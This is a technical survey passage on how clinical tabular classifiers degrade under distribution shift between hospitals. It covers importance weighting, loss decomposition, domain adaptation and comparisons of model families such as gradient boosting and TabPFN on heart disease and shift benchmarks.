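A classifier that has learned the correct risk for every combination of features stays correct under covariate shift, which changes only how common each combination is. But most classifiers approximate the risk, and training makes the approximation most accurate for the combinations that are most common in the source data.

In an invented example, a model predicts death from body temperature on admission.

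| | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at both hospitals | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of source patients | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Share of target patients | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Prediction of a straight-line model | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Same model, refitted with weights | 23% | 16% | 8% |

A model that estimates each group's risk separately is correct at both hospitals. A straight line is misspecified here because no choice of coefficients can produce a risk that is high at both ends of the temperature range. The least-squares line fitted at the source rises slightly with temperature because few source patients are cold. Its average prediction at the source is 13%, which matches the death rate there. At the target, it predicts an average risk of 12%, but 16.5% of patients die, and its prediction for cold patients is a third of their actual risk.

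A classifier also has to extrapolate for target patients unlike any at the source. The oldest patient in the Budapest heart disease data is 66. Suppose a model trained there adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age and predicts a 50% risk for a 66-year-old. It would predict 67% for an otherwise identical 80-year-old. If risk in fact levels off after 66, the correct prediction is still 50%. A model whose predicted risk levels off at 66 would fit the Budapest patients equally well, so testing on source data can't show which model is right. A patient whose individual values are all ordinary can also lie outside the source data if no source patient has the same combination.

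### Importance weighting

Importance weighting retrains the classifier on the source patients but counts each one according to how common such patients are at the target. The weight of a patient with features x is

w(x) = P(x) at target / P(x) at source

and training minimizes the average of w(x) times the error. Kouw and Loog show why this works under covariate shift. The correct weight is the ratio of the two joint distributions P(X, Y), and P(Y | X) cancels because it is the same at both hospitals. No outcomes from the target are necessary.

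In the temperature example, the weights are 5 for cold patients, 0.8 for normal ones and 0.75 for hot ones. The refitted line slopes downwards, and its average prediction at the target is correct, but it gives hot patients a risk of 8% instead of 20%. Because the model is still a straight line, weighting moves the errors towards patients who are rarer at the target.

Weighting helps little if the model is correctly specified. Kouw and Loog note that such a model converges to the same answer without weights once it has enough data, so the weights only add noise.

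With many features, nobody can count how common each combination is. One solution is the classifier that tells the hospitals apart, described earlier as a way of comparing them. It gives

w(x) = P(target | x) / P(source | x) × source patients / target patients

so if the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, a source patient with an 80% probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 4.

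A few large weights can make a dataset much smaller than it looks. A standard measure of this is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose an analyst trains on the 200 Long Beach patients, only six of them women, and wants to use the classifier at Cleveland, where 32% are women. Weighting by sex alone gives each woman a weight of 10.7 and each man 0.70, which reduces the effective sample size to about 51. Changing one woman's diagnosis then affects the classifier as much as changing the diagnoses of 15 men. If weighting by a second, independent feature shrank the sample by the same factor, the effective sample size would be about 13. Capping the largest weights reduces the noise, but the weighted source then no longer matches the target.

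Weighting fails where the hospitals' patients don't overlap. In a move from Cleveland to Switzerland, every Cleveland patient would get a weight of 0 because Swiss cholesterol is recorded as 0. An analyst would have to drop cholesterol before computing the weights. Weighting also can't help with the ten Swiss patients who are older than anyone in Budapest, because it only changes how heavily the Budapest patients count.

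### When the same values mean something else

Treatment is a common cause of concept shift in prognosis. If 20% of patients with certain admission measurements die at the source, and better care at the target reduces this to 15%, the source model overestimates risk for these patients at the target. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* adds that centres differ in how intensively they follow up patients. A centre that scans more often will presumably find more cancer recurrences, and find them earlier, even if its patients are no sicker.

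Definitions also change. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. They also describe the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools move patients between disease stages without changing anyone's health. In an invented example, 100 patients have stage I cancer. Ninety of them have a 90% chance of survival and ten, whose cancer has spread unnoticed, have a 60% chance, so 87% survive. Of 100 stage II patients, 40% survive. A hospital with better scanners moves the ten to stage II. Survival is now 90% in stage I and 42% in stage II, higher in both although no patient's chances have changed. A model that learned from the old stages and uses stage as a feature will therefore overestimate the risk of death in both.

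Measurements can differ even when the column names and units agree. Butler and colleagues mention body mass index, which some clinics measure and others calculate from what patients report, and the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness that can vary with the rater. Demographic features can also be recorded differently. One of the hospitals that *Beyond the Training Distribution* selects as an example of covariate shift has a larger share of patients with "unknown" or "other" ethnicity, which may reflect how its staff fill in the form as much as who its patients are.

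Such differences are hard to diagnose because different causes can produce the same feature values. In an example with invented numbers, the average lactate reading is 20% higher at the target than at the source. A source model adds 1 to the log-odds for each mmol/l of lactate, and it gives a target patient with a reading of 3.0 a risk of 29%. If the target's patients are sicker, this prediction is right. If the target's analyser reads 20% too high, the patient's true value is 2.5 and the risk is 20%. Importance weighting assumes the first explanation, so it would leave the error in place if the analyser were at fault.

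Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis case involving the same mistake. Investigators find that the input data differ between two hospitals and try importance weighting, which barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the right correction is to recalibrate the measurements. For lactate, a laboratory could run the same blood samples through both analysers and divide the target hospital's readings by 1.2, which requires no data on patient outcomes.

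Some domain adaptation methods try to do this automatically by transforming the source features to match the target's. Kouw and Loog illustrate the idea by shifting the ages of the Budapest patients upwards to match Long Beach. Such a shift would be right for a miscalibrated analyser, but it is hard to defend for age because it assumes that a Long Beach patient has the risk of a younger patient in Budapest. Kouw and Loog warn that matching the features doesn't guarantee that P(Y | X) will match.

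### What the target's features cannot show

Unlike a new analyser, a new treatment or outcome definition may not show up in the feature values, as in the earlier example of a hospital that diagnoses heart disease only at 70% narrowing. Such a change can be found only by checking outcomes or asking someone who knows how the hospital works.

A visible change, on the other hand, may be harmless, like the Swiss cholesterol zeros for a classifier that ignores cholesterol. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, explain why alarms based on features can't reliably separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Under covariate shift, accuracy changes only if the share of patients in the region where the classifier makes mistakes changes, but these alarms also react to shifts elsewhere. They tested many such alarms on tabular foundation models. One based on MMD went off every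 time both on heart disease data split by site, where accuracy fell by 15.6 points, and on a census dataset where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Their proposed monitor did not go off on the census data, but they state that concept shift and pure prior shift are outside its scope.

### How often real shifts change the relation

Research on dataset shift long focused on covariate shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which began as the WhyShift benchmark, examined whether real tabular data justify this focus. Its 2025 revision covers 172 source-target pairs from eight datasets. Changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind of shift, and training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

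The study covers tabular data in general, so the balance may differ between hospitals. The changes in P(Y | X) may also include some caused by a new class balance, which a hospital can correct with a single factor. Still, the result is evidence against assuming covariate shift by default.

Later work explains the result by variables missing from the tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 moves between places in three census datasets and attributes changes in P(Y | X) to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded causes that affect both the features and the outcome). In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue that a change in one hidden confounder can produce every kind of shift at once.

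Smoking is one example, again with invented numbers. At both hospitals, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a lung disease, and 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a cough. Within each group, patients with a cough are just as likely to have the disease as those without one. Neither hospital records smoking.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 60% |
| Patients with a cough | 28% | 44% |
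| Patients with the disease | 14% | 22% |
| Risk for a patient with a cough | 19% | 26% |

The features, the class balance and the risk given the features have all changed, although smokers are alike at both hospitals, and so are non-smokers. If the hospitals recorded smoking, this would be a pure covariate shift.

A developer might respond by keeping only features that cause the outcome, since causal relations should be the most stable. Reddy and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, diabetes and hypertension. Gradient boosting trained only on clearly causal features had an average accuracy of 81.2% on familiar data and 69.9% in new settings. With all available features, it averaged 85.2% and 77.0%, so it was more accurate in both and lost less accuracy in new settings. They attribute this to the fact that a feature that doesn't cause the outcome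 can stand in for a hidden cause. These are averages over mostly non-hospital data, so a particular feature, such as a missingness mask, could still mislead a classifier at a particular hospital.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient boosting and a tabular foundation model on nine datasets from WhyShift and a similar benchmark. Both models were less accurate on the datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift. The datasets involve different prediction tasks, however, so those with concept shift may simply be harder.

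### Splitting a loss into two parts

With outcomes from both hospitals, an analyst can estimate how much of a loss comes from different patients and how much from changed relations. Write eS(x) for the classifier's error rate among source patients with features x, and eT(x) for its error rate among target patients with the same features. Then

error at target - error at source = A + B

A = average of eS over target patients - average of eS over source patients

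B = average of (eT - eS) over target patients

A is the loss that would have occurred if only the mix of patients had changed. B is the additional loss that occurs because the same kinds of patients have different outcomes at the target hospital. Here is an invented example with age as the only feature.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 80% | 20% | |
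| Share of target patients | 50% | 50% | |
| Error at source | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Error at target | 12% | 33% | 22.5% |

The total loss is 9.5 points. With the source hospital's error rates and the target hospital's age mix, the error would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%. The change in age mix therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the loss, and the higher error rates within each age group account for the other 5. Most of those 5 points come from the older patients, whose error rose by 8 points, compared with 2 for the younger ones. When there are many features, the analyst replaces the group error rates with a model fitted at each hospital that predicts the classifier's error from the features, and averages the predictions.

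Retraining doesn't always help when A is large. Older patients may have a higher error rate because their outcomes are harder to predict, and then even the best possible model would do worse at a hospital with more of them. B also needs careful interpretation, because a new class balance changes P(Y | X) and so contributes to B. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, note that their version of the method also works with the outcome in place of the features. The analyst then compares the two hospitals' error rates among the sick and, separately, among the healthy. If both rates are the same at the two hospitals and only the share of sick patients differs, class balance explains the whole change in error.

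The formula breaks down if the target has patients unlike any at the source, because eS is unknown for them. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the hospitals on a shared population, made up mostly of the kinds of patients that are common at both. They weight each kind of patient in proportion to

P(x) at source × P(x) at target / [P(x) at source + P(x) at target]

and split the loss into three steps: from the source's patients to the shared population, from the source's relations to the target's within that population, and from there to the target's patients. In the age example, the shared population is 68% younger patients, and the steps cost 1.8, 3.9 and 3.8 points. The changed relation now accounts for 3.9 points instead of 5, because the shared population has fewer older patients than the target. The split therefore depends on whose patients serve as the standard, and an analyst shouldn't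 read much into a difference of a point or so.

Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each step. If the first is large, the target has more of the patients for whom the source model already predicted poorly, and reweighting the source data may help. If the second is large, the hospital probably needs new outcomes from its own patients, or additional features that make the relation between features and outcome more stable. If the third is large, the hospital needs data on the kinds of patients who were rare in the source data.

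### A readmission model at two hospitals

An average loss in performance can hide a much larger loss in one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method for finding such groups and the features responsible. The user sets a minimum group size and the smallest loss that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has a loss above that threshold because the mix of patients changed, and separately whether any has one because the relation between features and outcome changed. If so, it tests whether a change in one or a few features is enough to explain the loss. To avoid finding groups by chance, it searches for them in one part of the data and tests them in another.

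They applied it to a gradient boosting model that predicts unplanned readmission, trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital. The data had 27 features, with 7,468 records from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%. The test for changed patients found a group, 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4%.

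SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of change was the number of emergency department visits. If one hospital counts only visits to its own emergency department and another counts visits anywhere, for example, the distribution of counts will differ, and so will the risk that goes with a count of three. Singh, Xia and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this feature differently. After they corrected it, the loss from changed patients was no longer statistically significant in any group, so much of the apparent difference in patients came from how visits were counted. A changed relation between the features and the outcome may still explain part of the loss.

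Sometimes the cause is real and the model needs an update. In a second case, a neural network that predicts public health insurance coverage fell in accuracy by 13.7% when Singh, Xia and colleagues moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected group, and only for the demographic features that SHIFT had identified, raised the AUC to 0.748. The two confidence intervals overlap, but retraining for everyone also made predictions worse for some other patients.

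### The outcomes such an analysis needs

The two parts of a loss, A and B, require different data. A requires outcomes from the source but only features from the target, so an analyst can estimate it before the target has recorded any outcomes. B requires outcomes from both hospitals for patients with comparable features. Both hospitals must also define the outcome in the same way, or B will include the difference between their definitions.

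Measuring B takes many patients. In the age example, with 200 target patients whose outcomes are known, the 95% interval around the overall error of 22.5% would extend about 6 points on either side, more than the 5 points attributed to B. With 1,000 patients, it would extend 2.6 points. Finding an affected group is harder. In simulations with 8,000 patients from each hospital, SHIFT detected a change in the patients of a small group 94% of the time, but a change in a small group's relations only 56% of the time.

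A hospital with a few hundred outcomes can therefore estimate the total loss and perhaps compare two or three broad groups of features, but it can't expect to identify the responsible feature statistically. It can still ask how each hospital measures, counts and extracts the features that the classifier relies on most. In the readmission case, that check alone could have exposed the faulty visit count.

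## Which model families suffer most from which change

A classifier's structure partly determines how it responds to a shift, so a developer who expects a particular change can choose a model family accordingly. The structure determines where the class balance enters the predictions, how the model handles patients unlike any at the source hospital, and how a missing measurement affects the weights of the others. The drop in performance also depends on the hospitals and on how the developer prepared the data, and only experiments can measure it.

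### Where the class balance enters the model

Discriminant analysis contains the class balance P(Y) as an explicit number, so under pure prior shift the analyst only has to replace the source's share of sick patients with the target's. In logistic regression the intercept absorbs the class balance, and the analyst adds the logarithm of the odds factor to it, which is 2.8 for a move from Cleveland to Switzerland. The same addition works for gradient boosting, which starts from a constant and adds its trees' outputs on the log-odds scale, and for a neural network, whose last layer normally has an intercept.

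A random forest averages probabilities instead of log-odds, so it matters whether the correction for class balance comes before or after the averaging. Suppose one tree gives a patient a risk of 10% and another gives 50%. Their average is 30%, and multiplying the odds by the Swiss factor of 17 raises it to 88%. Applying the factor to each tree first gives 65% and 94%, which average 80%. Bayes' rule applies to calibrated probabilities, so the analyst should average the trees, recalibrate the result on held-back source patients, and only then correct it. Without recalibration, a forest may return exactly 0% or 100% for some patients, and no odds factor can change either value.

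A tabular foundation model receives the source patients and their outcomes as part of its input, known as the context. Nguyen and colleagues describe its prediction as an approximation of

P(y | x, context) = average of P(y | x, θ) over all processes θ

where each θ is a process that could have produced the data, and processes that fit the context better count for more. The class balance of the context therefore influences every prediction. An analyst can change it without retraining, by resampling the context to match the target's class balance or by adding local patients with known outcomes. But pretraining draws the context and the new patients from the same process, so the model treats the source's class balance as the target's unless the analyst intervenes.

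Nguyen and colleagues also resampled the test patients of ten datasets towards a very different class balance, while keeping the features within each class the same. The accuracy of TabPFN, a widely used tabular foundation model, barely changed. This fits the formula for accuracy, in which class balance matters only if sensitivity and specificity differ. The predicted probabilities may still have become wrong, because a change in class balance damages calibration before it affects accuracy.

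Prior shift therefore gives little reason to prefer one model family to another. Every family can use the same odds factor, and the important difference between them is how well calibrated their probabilities were before the move to a new hospital.

### Patients unlike those at the source

In the earlier Budapest example, a logistic regression predicted a risk of 50% at age 66, the highest age in the source data, and 67% at age 80. A tree ensemble would predict 50% at both ages, because no split can lie beyond the oldest source patient. Its prediction for age 80 would be right if risk levels off after 66, but too low if risk keeps rising.

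Tree ensembles limit the damage from impossible values because their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data. A tree ensemble trained at Cleveland would treat a cholesterol of 0 like the lowest cholesterol among Cleveland's patients. A logistic regression multiplies the false value by a coefficient, so its error grows with the size of the mistake.

Trees can also make errors within the source range, because they give every patient in a final group, or leaf, the same prediction. Suppose a leaf contains everyone aged 60 or over, and the actual risk is 30% for patients in their sixties and 50% for older ones. If 80% of the source patients in the leaf are in their sixties, the tree predicts 34% for everyone in it. If only 40% of the target patients in the leaf are in their sixties, their average risk is 42%. Smaller leaves reduce this error but require more source patients.

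Quadratic discriminant analysis can predict disease at unusually low values of a feature, even when sick patients have higher values on average. In an invented example with equally large classes, the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the healthy, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 among the sick. The predicted risk is 31% at a value of 0 and 96% at 3, but also 86% at -3, because the wider bell curve lies above the narrower one at both ends. A target hospital with unusually low values would get many false positives. Linear discriminant analysis avoids this reversal by assuming that both classes have the same spread.

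Most modern neural networks use units whose output is zero below some point and rises in a straight line above it. Far from the source patients, the network's log-odds therefore continue in straight lines, as in logistic regression. The source data hardly constrain the slopes of these lines, so two networks that agree on source patients can disagree strongly on target patients.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a tabular foundation model with a single attention layer makes the same prediction for all patients far enough from its context. The proof applies in the limit where the two populations no longer overlap, which they present as the end point of a trend, not a description of real cases. Their most extreme result fits that trend. TabPFN predicted forest type from maps and soil data with 90.4% accuracy at elevations of 2,000 to 2,500 metres, but only 6.9% above 3,000 metres with the same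 context. A tree ensemble would probably do poorly there too, since it would treat every site above 3,000 metres as if it were at 2,500.

### What each family does with a gap

Unlike newer model families, discriminant analysis can adjust to a missing feature without retraining or data from source patients. It models the distribution of the features, and a bell-shaped distribution over several features remains bell-shaped when the analyst removes one. If a hospital never records a feature, the analyst deletes its average and its row and column in the table of covariances, then recalculates the weights. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.5, removing the second raises the weight of the first from 0.67 to 1, the same as in a model built without the second. This method assumes that the gaps are random and the features are roughly bell-shaped.

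Logistic regression models only P(Y | X), so when a hospital doesn't measure one of the features, the fitted coefficients don't contain the information needed to adjust them for its absence. The hospital has to impute the missing values or obtain a model trained without that feature.

Many tree programs accept missing values directly. At each split during training, the program tries sending patients without a value down each branch and keeps the better choice as the default. The default branch therefore works like a missingness mask, even if the developer never added one. Trees trained on the Budapest data could learn that a missing ST slope suggests a healthy patient. At Cleveland almost nothing was missing, so training there had little or no basis for choosing a default. Programs then fall back on a fixed rule unrelated to the patient's risk, such as choosing the branch with more source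 patients.

Neural networks need a number for every input, so their predictions depend on how the developer fills in missing values. Randomly hiding values in the source data during training prepares the networks for incomplete records. Tabular foundation models can take a different set of patients as context for each hospital without retraining, so the analyst can delete a missing feature from the context and predict without it. The model then weights the remaining features suitably if the context has enough patients.

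An experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows how much these differences matter in practice. They trained seven types of model on complete data, then removed a growing share of the features at random from the test data and imputed the missing values. The table shows average accuracy on the two-class tasks, including one on heart disease.

| | All features | 20% removed | 40% removed | Loss at 40%, in points |
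|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.8% | 76.4% | 62.2% | 21.6 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 84.2% | 76.6% | 62.4% | 21.8 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 86.9% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 10.5 |
| Simple neural network | 80.5% | 78.1% | 74.3% | 6.2 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 81.3% | 74.4% | 66.6% | 14.7 |
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 86.9% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 27.1 |
| TabPFN v2 | 85.2% | 80.9% | 72.5% | 12.7 |

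A model's family doesn't reliably predict how much it loses. XGBoost and CatBoost both use gradient boosting, but XGBoost lost twice as much as CatBoost, and the three neural networks include both the model with the smallest loss and the one with the largest. CatBoost started out more accurate than the model with the smallest loss and was still more accurate at 40%.

The table doesn't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that TabPFN v2 is especially vulnerable to lost features. Their regression tasks don't support it either, since removing 40% of the features raised TabPFN's typical error from 0.93 to 1.03 and XGBoost's from 0.92 to 1.51. TabPFN lost more than XGBoost only on tasks with more than two classes, by 15.3 points against 12.5. The test also used imputed values, so it didn't test the trees' default branches.

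### Linear and Gaussian models on the heart disease data

In 2017, Kouw and Loog moved simple classifiers between all four heart disease centres, giving 12 source-target pairs. One was a least-squares classifier, a linear model that minimizes the average squared difference between its score and the outcome. The published values are consistent with outcomes coded as -1 for healthy and +1 for sick. With that coding, giving every patient a score of 0 produces an average squared error of 1.

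| Source | Tested at Cleveland | Tested in Budapest | Tested in Switzerland | Tested at Long Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | | 0.58 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Budapest | 0.64 | | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Switzerland | 1.70 | 2.10 | | 0.90 |
| Long Beach | 1.83 | 0.58 | 0.42 | |
| Trained at the target itself (lowest value) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

A model trained on the Cleveland patients had an error of 1.449 on the Swiss patients, compared with 0.213 for a model trained on the Swiss patients and their outcomes. Predicting that every Swiss patient was sick would have given an error of 0.26.

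Prior shift alone cannot explain the Swiss error of 1.449. At Cleveland, the least-squares error is about 0.46 and 45.9% of patients are sick. If all of that error came from the sick patients, their average error would be 0.46 / 0.459, or about 1.0. Pure prior shift leaves the error within each class unchanged, so in the Swiss data, where 93.5% of patients are sick, it could produce an error of at most 93.5% of 1.0, or about 0.94, and something else must have added at least 0.5.

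The missing measurements are the most likely cause. If Kouw and Loog replaced missing values with 0, nearly all Swiss patients had a vessel count of 0. At Cleveland, a low count is associated with a healthy heart, so these zeros would have lowered almost every Swiss patient's score. The 1989 Cleveland model was off by only 7 points on average in a similar group of Swiss patients, which suggests that such a large failure was avoidable.

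The Swiss-trained model failed for a simpler reason. Its training data included only eight healthy patients, so it learned mainly to predict disease for everyone. Its error at Long Beach, 0.904, is what a model would get by predicting the average Swiss outcome for every patient.

Kouw and Loog evaluated the two forms of discriminant analysis by how improbable the target's patients are under the source model. Their loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability density, so lower is better. Linear models fitted to the patients at Cleveland, Budapest and Long Beach had losses between -57 and -55 on those same hospitals' patients. The linear model trained on Swiss patients had losses of 495 at Long Beach, 650 at Budapest and 710 at Cleveland.

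The cholesterol zeros explain the Swiss model's loss at Cleveland better than the shortage of healthy patients does. Eight healthy patients are too few to estimate the spread of 13 features, but the linear version estimates one spread from all 123 Swiss patients, and its loss at Cleveland was the same as the quadratic version's. Because of the zeros, the model's estimate of the variation in cholesterol is close to zero, so it assigns almost no probability to a normal value at Cleveland. A single feature about 39 standard deviations from its source average would raise the loss by the amount seen at Cleveland.

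Such a loss may barely affect the diagnosis. Cholesterol is 0 among both healthy and sick Swiss patients, so an ordinary value is equally improbable in both classes, and most of the effect cancels in Bayes' rule. A model can also diagnose poorly despite a good loss. An adapted version of the Swiss model had a loss of -54 at Cleveland, close to that of a model trained there, but an AUC of only 0.59.

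### Why adaptation often made things worse

That adapted version came from a method that Kouw and Loog designed to do no worse than the source classifier. The method needs the source classifier's parameters and the target's features, but none of the source hospital's patient records, which helps if the hospital can't share them.

1. Start from the source classifier and assign each target patient a provisional probability of disease.
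2. Find the classifier with the lowest error under those assigned outcomes.
3. Change the assigned outcomes in the direction that most favours the source classifier over the new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes.

The adapted classifier differs from the source classifier only if it has a lower error under every possible set of outcomes. This guarantee covers the error that training minimizes, measured on the target patients used for adaptation, but not accuracy or AUC.

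Kouw and Loog compared it with four established methods of domain adaptation.

| Method | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer component analysis | Maps both hospitals' patients to a shared set of new features | Some mapping brings the hospitals together and keeps the classes apart |
| Kernel mean matching | Weights source patients to resemble the target's | P(Y given X) is unchanged, and the source covers the target's range |
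| Robust covariate shift adjustment | Does the same, but prepares for the worst errors in the weights | The same two assumptions |
| Robust bias-aware classifier | Prepares for the worst outcomes that still match the source's feature averages | The hospitals have similar feature averages |

The heart disease data violate all of these assumptions to some degree. The Swiss cholesterol zeros fall outside the range of Cleveland's patients, so kernel mean matching tends to give a few patients very large weights and the rest almost none. The bias-aware classifier relies on feature averages, which change when class balances and missing rates differ. Transfer component analysis often performed no better than chance, probably because its mapping mixed sick and healthy patients.

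Each of the four methods had a lower AUC than the cautious least-squares method in all 12 pairs. Kouw and Loog didn't report the unadapted classifier's AUC, but it should be almost the same as the cautious method's in nine of the 12 pairs, because their errors there are equal to three decimals.

| Average AUC | All 12 pairs | The nine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer component analysis | 0.526 | 0.497 |
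| Kernel mean matching | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Robust covariate shift adjustment | 0.578 | 0.582 |
| Robust bias-aware classifier | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Cautious least-squares method | 0.730 | 0.699 |

So adaptation probably did harm in most of these moves. Kernel mean matching is the cleanest comparison because it also trains a least-squares classifier and differs mainly in how it weights the training examples. The other methods use different classifiers, and Kouw and Loog fixed several of these methods' settings in advance, so better tuning might have helped.

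The same methods did much better on easier problems. *Target Contrastive Pessimistic Discriminant Analysis* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) applied them to predicting rain at four Australian weather stations. Average AUCs were 0.68 for kernel mean matching and 0.79 to 0.83 for the other three, compared with 0.83 for the cautious versions of discriminant analysis. In the 2017 paper, Kouw and Loog also selected unrepresentative source samples from seven other datasets while keeping the class balance fixed. Three of the four methods had average AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70, the same as the cautious versions. The methods can work, but a hospital without outcome data can't check whether it meets their assumptions.

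Neural networks can be trained under the same assumptions. In *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a network on health records with a penalty that reduces the difference between the two hospitals' average internal representations. A second part of the network collects the remaining differences and links them to medical concepts, so doctors can inspect what the adaptation removed. The method assumes that covariate shift is the only change.

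When class balance differs between hospitals, penalizing differences in their average representations pushes the classifier toward errors. Suppose a network represents every sick patient as 1 and every healthy one as 0. The averages are 0.459 at Cleveland and 0.935 in Switzerland. Lowering the Swiss average to match Cleveland's would mean representing some sick patients as healthy, and they would make up 47.6% of all Swiss patients. A penalty is weaker than a strict requirement, so the actual harm could be smaller. Weighting the source patients to match the target's class balance first would avoid this problem.

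### Tabular foundation models on the heart disease data

Nguyen and colleagues gave TabPFN labelled records of patients from Cleveland as context. It was 82.4% accurate on other Cleveland patients and 66.8% accurate on patients in Budapest, a fall of 15.6 points. Predicting that every Budapest patient was healthy would have been 63.9% accurate.

The change in class balance explains little of this. Under pure prior shift, the fall is

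change in the share of sick patients × (sensitivity - specificity)

The share fell by 9.8 points. With an accuracy of 82.4% at Cleveland, sensitivity can exceed specificity by at most 32 points, so prior shift accounts for at most about 3 of the 15.6 points. The rest must come from missing measurements, different patients or different definitions, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

TabPFN may have ranked the Budapest patients reasonably well but placed many of them on the wrong side of the 50% threshold, though accuracy alone can't confirm this. A hospital could correct that error with local outcomes. Lost information is probably not the main problem, because two of the cautious linear methods in the 2017 experiment had an AUC of 0.88 on the same transfer. If the scores are bell-shaped, that AUC allows an accuracy of about 80% at a suitable threshold.

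Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a proposed remedy, was pretrained on synthetic data in which the underlying process changes gradually over time. On the same move, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.6%, a slightly larger drop (16.2 points) than the standard model's. The two models' results in Budapest differ by only three or four of 294 patients. Across 15 datasets, however, the variant was on average 1.4 points less accurate on the shifted data than the standard model, and every shift that harmed the standard model also harmed the variant. Pretraining on gradual drift is poor preparation for the abrupt differences in patients and records between hospitals.

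Changing the hospital or the kind of patient doesn't always reduce accuracy. TabPFN's accuracy on tissue images, which another network had converted to tables, fell from 95.3% to 86.4% when the images came from a new hospital. In data on diabetes readmissions, its accuracy rose from 88.6% on emergency admissions to 90.9% on elective ones. These tests didn't include logistic regression or trees, so they don't show whether foundation models such as TabPFN lose more accuracy than older families.

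### XGBoost against TabPFN on shift benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues compared the model families directly on six datasets from WhyShift and three from TableShift. TableShift is a 2023 benchmark of tabular datasets with natural shifts, and its tasks include diabetes and hospital readmission. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both concept shift and covariate shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The table gives each model's average rank among the seven, where 1 is best, over accuracy, AUC and two other measures.

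| | Unshifted data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| ModernNCA | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Simple neural network | 6.75 | 6.00 |

The ranking of model families hardly changes under shift. Gradient boosting performs best under shift mostly because it also performs best without shift, so the benchmark gives little evidence that tree-based models are inherently more resistant. A developer who picked the best model on source data would usually have made the right choice in this benchmark.

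The comparison also puts TabPFN at a disadvantage, because version 2 works best with fewer than 10,000 training rows and eight of the nine datasets have more. The result could differ at a hospital with a few hundred patients, like those in the heart disease data. Newer versions of TabPFN have appeared since this 2025 comparison.

Some of TabPFN's low scores come from the decision threshold. On unshifted data from the diabetes survey, its AUC was 0.816 and XGBoost's was 0.807. But its balanced accuracy was 0.510, compared with 0.567 for XGBoost, because at a threshold of 50% it classed nearly everyone as free of diabetes. Lowering the threshold would correct much of the low balanced accuracy for either model.

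The division into concept and covariate shift is also somewhat doubtful. For the TableShift datasets, Cheng and colleagues measured concept shift by comparing a neural network's internal values for source and target inputs. That calculation uses no outcomes from the target, so it can't detect a change in P(Y | X). For WhyShift they used the method of splitting a loss, which detects such changes because it uses outcomes from both places.

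### What follows from structure and what has evidence

The first three columns after the family's name follow from each model's structure. The last column contains measurements, all from the studies above.

| Family | Prior shift (derived) | Patients outside the source range (derived) | Missing measurements (derived) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | Replace P(Y) | Linear version extrapolates; quadratic version can reverse | Delete the feature and recalculate the weights | Cautious versions had average AUCs of 0.71 (linear) and 0.65 (quadratic) over 12 heart disease moves |
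| Logistic regression and other linear models | Adjust the intercept | Extrapolate in a straight line | Other weights stay wrong unless imputation corrects them | Least-squares error of 1.45 from Cleveland to Switzerland, against 0.21 for a local model |
| Random forests | Average, recalibrate, then correct | Flat | Imputation or default branches | Lost 21.6 points with 40% of features removed |
| Gradient boosting | Adjust the starting constant | Flat | Default branches act as a mask | Lost 10.5 to 21.8 points with 40% removed; best ranks on shifted benchmarks |
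| Neural networks | Recalibrate, then adjust the last intercept | Usually extrapolate, with a poorly determined slope | Depend on imputation; can train with hidden values | Lost 6.2 to 27.1 points with 40% removed |
| Tabular foundation models | Resample the context or correct the output | One constant prediction, in an idealized limit | Delete the feature from the context | Lost 12.7 points with 40% removed, and 15.6 points from Cleveland to Budapest |

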